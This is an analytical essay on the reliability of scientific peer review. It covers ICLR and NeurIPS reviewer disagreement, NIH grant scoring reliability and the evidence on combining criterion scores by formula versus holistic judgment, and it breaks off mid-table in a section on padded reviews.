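Kitch and Shah estimate that removing commensuration bias would change nearly 16% of ICLR's decisions. They get this figure by comparing two simulated conferences:

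1. In the first, they average the overall ratings that reviewers gave each paper and accept the papers with the highest averages, up to ICLR's acceptance rate of 29%.
2. In the second, they replace every rating with the one that the shared mapping gives for that review's criterion scores, then average and accept in the same way.
3. They count the papers whose decision differs.

ICLR made 18,789 accept or reject decisions, so 16% is about 3,000 papers. If both simulated conferences accept the same number of papers, each accepts about 1,500 that the other rejects, which is over a quarter of all accepted papers.

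The figure is high partly because so many papers are close to the cutoff. In the first simulated conference, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level, which shifts the average of four reviews by half a point, would change the decision for about 30% of papers. Almost any adjustment to the ratings would therefore change many decisions, even one that only removed the effects of rounding. Ties also raise the figure. The average of four even numbers is always a multiple of 0.5, so many papers have exactly the same average, and the choice among those at the cutoff is arbitrary. The fitted ratings are finer and break many of these ties, which changes decisions even where reviewers agree about the mapping.

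To estimate how much of the 16% has nothing to do with reviewers' priorities, one could simulate reviewers who all follow the shared mapping and round to the nearest permitted rating, then count the decisions that change.

ICLR's area chairs don't follow a cutoff either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They found that the acceptance rate climbs gradually with the average rating:

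| Average rating (within 0.125) | Papers accepted |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% |
| 4.5 | 15.4% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% |
| 6.0 | 73.5% |

Pooling six years smooths this curve somewhat, because the acceptance threshold changed from year to year. But in the range the table covers, which is where the simulation puts its sharp cutoff, the chairs regularly accept papers with lower averages and reject papers with higher ones. They read the reviews and the discussion, so they may already discount a rating that doesn't match the reviewer's own comments. If so, correcting the rating would change fewer real decisions than simulated ones.

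A paper's topic also helps predict the decision after accounting for its rating and the year. At ratings of about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. These are the extremes among 55 topics over several years, so they exaggerate the usual difference. In 2026 alone, two topics typically differed by about 6 percentage points. Chance could account for much of that, since two groups of 70 papers with the same underlying acceptance rate of 30% would typically differ by about 5 points. But Xu and colleagues find a statistically significant effect when they test all the topics together.

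They also found that topics where acceptance is harder required higher scores on both soundness (3.48 compared with 3.31) and contribution (3.52 compared with 3.29). If chairs were weighting the criteria differently by topic, for example by caring more about soundness in mature fields and more about contribution in new ones, these topics should require a higher score on one criterion and a lower score on the other. The pattern therefore looks more like a higher overall standard than different weights, though the same score may not mean the same thing in every field. A shared mapping from criterion scores to ratings wouldn't remove such differences, because they arise when chairs turn ratings into decisions.

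Kitch and Shah acknowledge that real decisions don't follow a strict cutoff, and that reviewers can have good reasons to depart from the shared mapping, such as a consideration missing from the form. If a reviewer rates a paper 2 because its main result is already in a textbook, and the criterion scores don't fully reflect this, the simulation replaces the 2 with a higher number and may accept the paper. It treats that review the same way as one from a reviewer with eccentric priorities.

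The simulation measures how much the outcome depends on departures from the average mapping. It doesn't show that the 3,000 changed decisions would be better, because the average mapping may itself undervalue something important. One way to find out would be to have a second, independent group of reviewers rate the same papers. If the fitted ratings predicted the second group's verdicts better than the original ratings did, that would suggest the departures were mostly noise. If the original ratings did better, the shared mapping would be discarding information that reviewers noticed but couldn't record in three scores.

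## Repeated reviews: how much reviewers disagree and where

A conference or funder can find out how much a verdict depends on who reviews a submission by having a second group judge the same work independently. NeurIPS has done this twice, and researchers have done something similar with NIH applications. The results show how much reviewers disagree in total, but further evidence is needed to tell whether they disagree about the criterion scores or about how to turn those scores into a verdict.

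### Two committees at NeurIPS

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They split the conference's reviewers at random into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version run in 2021, in which neither committee knew the other was judging the same paper.

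| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The random figure for 2021 is the share of papers the two committees would have disagreed on if each had accepted 22.7% by lottery, which is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often, but a new committee would still have replaced about half the accepted papers. The 2021 count treats 118 papers as rejected by both committees, though their authors had withdrawn them after seeing the reviews. Excluding these papers raises the disagreement rate to 26.6%.

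In 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.58 before authors responded. If scores follow a bell curve, then with that correlation and an acceptance rate of 22.7%, a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. Disagreement in scores is therefore enough to explain the disagreement in decisions.

Many of the split decisions were close. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a level, and if such near misses count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed chairs the other committee's reviews and got responses about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair kept the original decision, and in 7%, the chair preferred the other committee's. Some committees had disagreed about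 the value of a contribution, while in other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or close prior work that the other missed. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, with three in common. They also disagreed about which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 and the other 22, again with three in common. An ethics flag can work as a gate only if reviewers notice the same problems.

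Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews that looked more promising, which could have made the committees disagree more. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee with the higher average score. But the conference accepted just two of those papers, so replying to only one committee can't explain many of the 203 splits.

### The dispute over low agreement

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers rate 25 NIH applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. The estimated reliability was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

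Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications:

reliability = variance between applications / (variance between applications + variance between reviews of the same application)

A value of 1 means that reviewers of the same application always give it the same score, and 0 means that two reviews of the same application are no more alike than reviews of different applications.

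Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, reply that the 25 applications were too similar in quality for this test. NIH had funded all of them, either on first submission or after revision, which put them in roughly the top 18%. When applications differ little in quality, reliability falls even if reviewers are just as careful. With only two or three reviews per application, standard methods can also estimate reliability as exactly zero when it is actually higher.

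They show the effect using 2,076 applications from NIH's full range. One reviewer's overall score had a reliability of 0.34, and a three-reviewer average had a reliability of 0.61. The reliability estimate dropped to exactly zero once they had discarded about 31% of the applications, those with the worst averages. They found nearly the same pattern in 72 applications to another biomedical program.

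This test exaggerates the effect, though, because Erosheva and colleagues chose the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they then estimated. That groups together applications whose scores were good partly by luck and makes their averages artificially similar. NIH's panels had selected Pier and colleagues' applications separately, before the study's reviewers saw them. Suppose that selection was as reliable as a three-reviewer average, scores follow a bell curve, and reviewers' errors are the same size throughout the range. Keeping the top 18% would then lower the reliability of one review from 0.34 to about 0.21. Even a perfect selection would lower it only to about 0.10. The narrow range therefore explains much of the low agreement, but 0.21 is still above Pier and colleagues' confidence interval.

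Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, avoided the problem of too few reviews by having 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviews of each. NIH eventually funded all the projects, but half of the applications were versions it had initially turned down. Forscher and colleagues estimate that overall impact scores from three reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. The applications' range of quality was wider than in the 2018 study but still narrower than in NIH's full pool, so the low figure fits both explanations.

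The closeness of reviewers' scores is a poor guide to their reliability. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders, scored on a scale from 1 to 7. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were only 0.54 points from the application's average, the smallest gap of the four funders, but the reliability of one review was also the lowest, at 0.18. At the Kavli Trust, the gap was 1.00 points and the reliability 0.26. Dam's applications got very similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order. Similar scores across applications may also explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on EU grant proposals, which generally scored well.

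A funder that supports 10 to 20% of applications has to choose among the strong ones, so the reliability of zero among strong applications is the relevant figure for that decision. Erosheva and colleagues are right, though, that it doesn't make the whole process arbitrary. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application met a hypothetical funding standard for 81 to 82% of the weaker applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that difference arises because, when few applications meet the standard, two reviewers will often agree by chance to reject one.

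### What panel discussion changes

Panels discuss applications partly to resolve such disagreements. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested whether discussion brings different panels to the same conclusion. The study used four panels modelled on NIH's, with 42 experienced reviewers and a pool of 25 cancer research applications. Each panel assigned three reviewers to each application and discussed the better-scoring half.

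They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would produce, and negative for anything worse:

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | -0.052 |

Members of each panel came to agree with each other during discussion, but the panels' scores moved further apart. One application had preliminary averages of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 in the three panels that discussed it. The panels' final scores, on the scale from 10 to 90, were 20, 29 and 50. A score of 20 would probably be enough for funding, but a score of 50 would not.

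The fall from 0.231 to -0.052 may overstate the change. The first figure appears to cover all the applications, while the others can cover only those that panels discussed, which were more alike. A fairer comparison uses the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, for which the typical gap between the panels' highest and lowest averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points. With so few applications, this increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.051).

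Pier and colleagues also recorded 71 moments when panelists explained or challenged a score. In one, all three assigned reviewers had given an application a 4. The chair remarked that this was a very favorable score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to a worse score of 5. That panel's final score was 50, while another panel gave the same application a 30. The chair had pointed out no new flaw, so the reviewers seem to have changed how they used the scale. Another reviewer agreed that a 4 was partly meant to encourage the applicants to resubmit. Members of a panel can agree on how to use the scale, but other panels may use it differently.

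Larger studies offer little sign that discussion brings groups closer together, though they don't show that it pushes them apart. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees' average scores rose from 0.575 before author responses and discussion to 0.586 afterwards. Pier and colleagues cite a 2012 Finnish study in which two panels judged the same 65 applications and discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

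The 2014 NeurIPS scores also suggest that members of a committee agree with each other more than with outsiders. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance in scores into 1.28 for differences between papers, 0.24 for reviewers' general strictness and 1.27 for opinions particular to one reviewer. After correcting for strictness, averages of three reviews should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, but the two committees' averages had a correlation of only 0.55. (Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 with 0.50, which is the prediction for single reviews.) In their simulation with three reviewers, the second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first accepted, whereas the real figure was about 50%. They note that a sample this small could produce such a gap by chance. But the larger 2021 experiment found about 49%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Reviewers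 of the same paper may have influenced each other, which would make their opinions look like a property of the paper.

### At which step reviewers disagree

The NeurIPS experiments can't show whether reviewers disagreed about the criteria or combined them differently. On the 2021 form, reviewers were asked to discuss originality, quality, clarity and significance, but to rate the paper with a single number.

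Pier and colleagues' 2018 study examined written comments as well as ratings, and found that reviewers did not agree on how to translate a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent with their own habits but differed from the others. They may have used different mappings from comments to scores, or different parts of the scale. However, a fatal design flaw and a missing reference each count as one weakness, so reviewers who shared a mapping could still give different scores to applications with equal counts.

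NIH's criterion scores allow a more direct estimate. In their 2020 study of race, Erosheva and colleagues modelled preliminary overall scores, first without the criterion scores and then with them. They report how much overall scores still varied, as standard deviations. They don't add these up, but squaring and adding them shows how much of the disagreement the criterion scores account for:

| Variance in overall scores | Without criterion scores | With criterion scores |
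|---|---|---|
| Between reviewers (general strictness) | 0.507² = 0.26 | 0.286² = 0.08 |
| Between reviews, not otherwise explained | 1.300² = 1.69 | 0.565² = 0.32 |
| Total | 1.95 | 0.40 |

About a fifth of the variance remains (0.40 / 1.95 = 21%). So when two reviewers give an application different overall scores, they have usually already given it different criterion scores.

The remaining fifth is an upper estimate of how much reviewers differ in combining criteria, because it also includes differences in how they use the overall scale, considerations the form leaves out, and rounding. Rounding to whole numbers adds a variance of about 1/12, or 0.08, which is a fifth of this remainder.

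The remaining disagreement can still affect funding near the cutoff, where a difference of 0.3 points can matter. A variance of 0.40 per review gives the average of three reviews a standard deviation of √(0.40/3) = 0.37 points. A modest share of the disagreement can therefore change many verdicts when applications have similar scores. Similarly, in the ICLR simulation, removing departures from the shared mapping changed nearly 16% of decisions.

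Differences in how strict reviewers are overall explain little of their disagreement, so training reviewers to use the scale in the same way would leave most of it in place. These differences account for 13% of the variance between NIH reviews of the same application, and 16% at NeurIPS in 2014. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that removing them would bring Norwegian reviewers' scores only about 1.5% closer together. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or got the more complex applications.

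The variance calculation has the same weakness as the regressions on NIH's records, because reviewers may choose the overall score first and fit the criterion scores to it. In *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results*, Rons and Spruyt (2006) similarly suggest that when an expert's opinion of a research team differs from other experts' opinions, all of that expert's ratings may shift together. They studied ratings of teams at two Belgian universities. Where the experts agreed most, the teams' average ratings on different criteria correlated at 0.93 to 0.96.

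There is some evidence that reviewers judge at least one criterion partly independently of their overall verdict. In Forscher and colleagues' study, three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.3 on the investigator criterion, compared with about 0.2 on overall impact. If the investigator score only followed the overall score, it should have been no more reliable. Reviewers could judge investigators by counting grants and publications, which would make them agree whether or not those counts predict good research. On significance, by contrast, it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. These results don't show how often reviewers score the other criteria before reaching a verdict.

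### What adding reviewers achieves

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging k reviews divides the error variance by k and leaves the differences between submissions unchanged. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one review:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, three reviewers reach 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and ten reach 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. The benefit of each extra reviewer shrinks as the panel grows:

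| Reliability of one review | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |

A reliability of 0.3 is realistic for a broad range of submissions. The formula also gives the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of k reviewers. If each NeurIPS committee gave a paper three reviews, the correlations of 0.55 and 0.58 between committees imply a reliability of about 0.3 for one review. That is close to the 0.34 for NIH applications. The 0.08 in the table's first row follows from Forscher and colleagues' estimate, which covers only projects that NIH eventually funded.

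Few funders could afford the numbers in the last column. Hesselberg and colleagues found that the Norwegian funders used about 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which gave a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65, and would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75. Even a reliability of 0.81, which NeurIPS would reach with ten reviewers per paper, would leave many close decisions to chance. If NeurIPS then accepted 22.7% of papers, a second committee would reject about a third of the papers that the first accepted, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

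The formula applies to both errors in the criterion scores and differences in the mapping, as long as they are independent between reviewers. Averaging can't remove errors that reviewers share. The formula counts these as differences between submissions, because they move every reviewer's score for a submission in the same direction. Suppose that one review has a reliability of 0.3, but a third of the variation that reviewers agree on comes from a shared preference for fashionable topics. With enough reviewers, the reliability of the average score would approach 1, but a third of the variation in that average would still come from this preference.

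Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and choose badly. They therefore checked whether reviewers' scores predicted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not the best ones. However, citations are a flawed measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens the correlation just as it lowered the reliability of scores for strong NIH applications.

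## Controlled experiments on structured and holistic judgment

Researchers can test whether scoring each criterion improves verdicts by asking some judges for criterion scores and others for a single overall score, then comparing the results. Records of past reviews don't allow this comparison, because every reviewer in them filled in the same form. Researchers can also test the combining step alone by using a formula to add up scores that an expert has already given.

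### One rating or five

NIH once declined to replace the single number reviewers gave each application with separate ratings because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, ran that comparison at scientific conventions. Participants either gave a presentation one overall rating or rated it on each of five criteria.

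The separate ratings had higher inter-rater reliability in four of the six sessions, and three of these differences were statistically significant. The difference was also significant across all sessions combined. In a second experiment, on posters, the separate ratings were again more reliable, but the difference was not significant.

The separate ratings also varied less in 35 of 43 sessions, but this is weaker evidence because scores can be close together and still be unreliable, as the Norwegian funders' records showed.

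The gain in reliability may come partly from combining five ratings, which cancels out some of the random error in each. NIH's 2009 form wouldn't automatically provide this benefit, because reviewers choose the overall score themselves after scoring the five criteria.

Greater agreement doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict crop size. The experts largely agreed, but a model of a typical expert's ratings correlated only weakly with the actual yield.

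Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, tested the two methods against people's own preferences. In the first two of three studies, participants rated colleges as a whole, rated each of four characteristics separately, and chose between colleges in pairs. The researchers then combined the separate ratings, once with equal weights and once with weights based on how important each participant considered each characteristic.

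Both combinations followed the colleges' characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. But this test favors them, since a sum of ratings of four characteristics will follow those characteristics. Someone who cared about low fees only at colleges with good teaching would look inconsistent on this test. The paired choices are a fairer test. The combined ratings matched these choices better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges to judge, but not when there were 60.

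Participants in all three studies nevertheless preferred giving overall ratings. The third study, on job applicants, tested the explanation that overall ratings make it easier to include appealing considerations that shouldn't count. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that it is why people prefer overall ratings.

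### Equal weights and even random ones

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and scoring the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on the doctors' feature scores did predict survival.

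The regression had an advantage because its weights were fitted to the survival times. The doctors did not have those times, and they were rating severity, not forecasting survival. The study therefore shows that the feature scores contained information missing from the overall ratings, but not that a formula chosen in advance would have captured that information.

Dawes also compares judges with formulas that make no use of the outcome. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual results in five tasks:

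| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
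| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A model of the judge is a weighted sum fitted to the judge's own predictions and then used in the judge's place. The results for random weights are averages over 10,000 sets of weights, which were random except that each weight's sign matched whether the fact should count for or against. All the formulas use standardized scores, which have the same spread on every scale.

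Equal weights beat the average judge in all five tasks. One comparison is shaky because the Oregon admissions committee's figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

The last column overstates regression's accuracy, because the weights were tested on the same data that produced them. On new data, regression weights did worse than equal weights in three of the four tasks for which Dawes gives a figure. He estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights. A funder with five criteria would therefore need to know how 75 to 100 projects turned out.

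Different weights often produce similar results. Doubling the weight of one of two uncorrelated criteria gives totals that correlate at 0.80 with those from doubling the other. If the criteria correlate at 0.6, as approach typically does with the other NIH criteria, the two sets of totals correlate at 7/7.4 = 0.95.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that reviewers' mappings can change many verdicts, because a correlation of 0.95 still allows different verdicts near a cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and a funder supports the top fifth of applications, switching between those two sets of weights would replace about 18% of the winners. Weights can therefore greatly affect individual applicants while making little difference to how well the scores predict success overall.

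A model of a judge usually outperforms that judge because it applies the same weights every time. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for their models. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, which had very uneven distributions, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone predicted the outcome correctly for 80% of the firms.

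### Experts and formulas in hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study compared a formula with experts who combined the same kind of information by judgment. With one partial exception, the formula never had information that the experts lacked, and the experts often had more.

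Some of the formulas used regression weights, which look better in the original sample than they would in a new one. Kuncel and colleagues therefore report two corrected estimates. The first estimates how well a formula would predict if its weights were ideal for the whole population, and the second how well the existing weights would predict for a new group of people:

| Outcome | Samples | Expert | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new group |
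|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Career advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| College or graduate grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues emphasize the first estimate, under which formulas predict job performance over 50% better than experts do. Under the second, the advantage is 43% for job performance and disappears for career advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades. Experts don't beat formulas on average for any outcome, though in one study of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

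*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covers 39 studies in which expert assessors combined the evidence by judgment. Their recommendations were still useful predictors of job performance.

### Why consistency matters so much

Psychologists use an equation called the lens model to separate the reasons for an expert's accuracy. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, give it as

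accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome. G is how closely the expert's usual weights match the best ones, and Rs is how consistently the expert applies them. C represents valid knowledge that the weighted sum leaves out.

Suppose the best formula has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and an expert has a G of 0.9, an Rs of 0.7 and no extra knowledge (C = 0). The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.32. If the expert applied the same weights with perfect consistency, it would rise to 0.45. To match the formula's 0.5 without becoming more consistent, the expert would need a C of about 0.30. Kuncel and colleagues cite an earlier review of such studies, in which C was typically zero or very small.

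Yu and Kuncel tested how much consistency matters, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. After interviews, tests and group exercises, psychologists scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined their scores into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well these overall ratings, and formulas that used the same seven scores, predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance.

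They simulated two kinds of random weighting, 10,000 times each. In one, they drew a single set of positive weights and applied it to every candidate. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate.

| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
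| Same random weights for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Simulations in which the same random weights beat experts | 77% | 100% | 100% |

A crude rule can beat the experts who supplied its scores because it uses their knowledge of the candidates but combines the scores the same way every time. At Company B, the experts predicted performance about as well as a procedure that weighted the scores at random for each candidate. They may have had information beyond the seven scores, such as résumés, but it didn't help them enough to beat the formula.

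However, each sample pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists, with too few candidates per psychologist to analyze each psychologist separately. Some of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from psychologists who each had stable priorities but differed from one another. A fixed formula removes variation both within and between judges, which helps a review panel because different people usually judge different applicants.

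### When a fixed rule should lose

A formula can only use the facts it scores. The psychologist Paul Meehl called rare, decisive facts "broken-leg" cues. For example, a formula may predict that someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert who spots such a fact can beat the formula, but they argue that these cases are rare by definition and that people see exceptions too often, so over time their mistakes outweigh their insights.

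Conference organizers can foresee some decisive problems, such as fatal errors in proofs, so they can add a pass/fail check for these and use a formula for the remaining papers. Someone still needs the authority to overrule the formula when an unforeseen problem arises, such as a result copied from an obscure thesis. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that people who depart from a formula should record why, which would let researchers check whether the exceptions were justified. If the same good reason kept appearing, the organization could add it to the criteria.

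The education researcher Royce Sadler objects more broadly to criteria that assessors fix in advance. In a keynote talk, he argues that using such criteria often produces unsound judgments and has weak theoretical support, despite its popularity in education. He contrasts it with making an overall judgment first and then explaining the reasons for it. Judging in that order lets assessors respond to qualities that nobody thought to list, but they could also be influenced by the illegitimate considerations that Arkes and colleagues tested for in 2010.

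Adding up criterion scores can work well even when the criteria interact. In the ellipse task, experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying the scores for size, shape and grayness in pairs and adding the three products. The effect of each feature therefore depended on the others, yet an equal-weight sum of the scores correlated at 0.97 with the true values. Dawes explains that a sum works well as long as a higher score on each criterion predicts a better outcome, whatever the other scores are.

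A sum can still go wrong for very uneven submissions. Suppose a paper's value is its soundness multiplied by its importance, each scored from 0 to 10. A paper with scores of 9 and 1 is worth 9, and one with scores of 4 and 4 is worth 16, but their sums are 10 and 8, so adding the scores ranks the less valuable paper higher. A sum also fails if a high score on a criterion is good for some submissions and bad for others. NIGMS gives the example of a shared resource, for which a lot of innovation may be undesirable.

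Formulas beat experts at predicting outcomes that researchers could measure, such as grades or job performance. Funders and conferences have no agreed measure of a project's or paper's worth, so these results are also difficult to apply to peer review. A fixed rule would still make their verdicts more consistent, but if its weights were wrong, it would apply the same mistake to every submission.

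Dawes describes one way to choose weights without an outcome. In 1974, Denver's police wanted to adopt a new bullet, and they and their opponents argued over particular bullets. Two researchers instead asked policymakers which effects mattered and asked ballistics experts to score the bullets on those effects, which kept technical judgments separate from judgments about what mattered. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The city council accepted the bullet they found, which was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause injury. The choice of weights mattered less than it might have because all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on one of these two effects and no better on the other.

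### Delaying the overall judgment

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a procedure that structures the criterion scores but leaves the final combination to human judgment. They call it the Mediating Assessments Protocol, and it has three steps:

1. The people making the decision choose a handful of criteria in advance.
2. They score each criterion separately, using only the evidence relevant to it and without considering how much it matters to the decision.
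3. They discuss the overall verdict only once they can see all the scores together.

The procedure is meant to keep an early impression from influencing everything that follows. Kahneman and colleagues recommend scoring by comparison with known cases, such as asking whether a company's founder belongs with the very best founders the investors have met. They also recommend assessing the most important criteria first, such as whether a new technology works at all. A fact that rules out the whole deal, such as accounting fraud, ends the process immediately. These rules resemble gates, but the procedure has no formula for combining the remaining criteria. Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit weights because executives reject them and because weights leave no room for intuition about how the criteria interact.

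The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits overall intuitive ratings, which predicted the recruits' success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. The average of those scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. Interviewers also gave an intuitive rating after scoring the traits. This rating was useful too, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

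There is much less evidence for the full procedure. Kahneman and colleagues describe one venture capital firm that adopted its main features. Members of the firm said it saved time and pointed to several investments on which they believed they had made a better decision. Kahneman and colleagues give no comparison group or investment returns, and write that quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

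Yu and Kuncel's results also cast some doubt on the last step. Their psychologists scored seven qualities before giving an overall rating, and the sum of the scores still predicted performance at least as well as that rating. But a psychologist's scores for a candidate may have influenced each other, which the protocol tries to prevent. The army result suggests adding the delayed judgment to a formula as one more score instead of letting it replace the formula. Yu and Kuncel also suggest this, along with averaging several experts' ratings.

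None of these studies isolates the effect of asking for the overall score first or last, but Dawes offers a hint from research on couples. Participants recorded how often they had sex and how often they argued, and researchers subtracted the second number from the first. The difference correlated with self-reported happiness at 0.40 among 27 people in Oregon and at 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. Dawes suggests that the correlation may have been higher in Texas because the researcher there asked about happiness after the couples had kept their records rather than before.

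A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but the two studies involved different people and researchers, so the order may not be the cause. Even if the order was the cause, the records might have made people judge their relationships more accurately or changed what they were judging. One participant decided to divorce after realizing that the couple argued more than they had sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore recommends asking about the relationship first, the opposite of the order Kahneman and colleagues recommend.

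Reviewers who give the overall score first may choose criterion scores to justify it, while those who give it last may neglect anything missing from the criteria. A good test would be to assign the order at random and check which order produces overall scores that better predict an independent outcome.

### Padded reviews

Even when judges score criteria, an irrelevant feature can influence all the scores at once. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this with reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022. They made longer versions of ten reviews without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out answers the reviewer had already given by ticking a box. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

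The experiment randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs, none of whom had handled the paper in question, to evaluate either the original or the padded version of one review. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and, on a scale from -2 to 2, how far they agreed with a positive statement about each of four criteria.

| | Increase from padding | Increase as a share of the scale's range |
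|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.56 | 9% |
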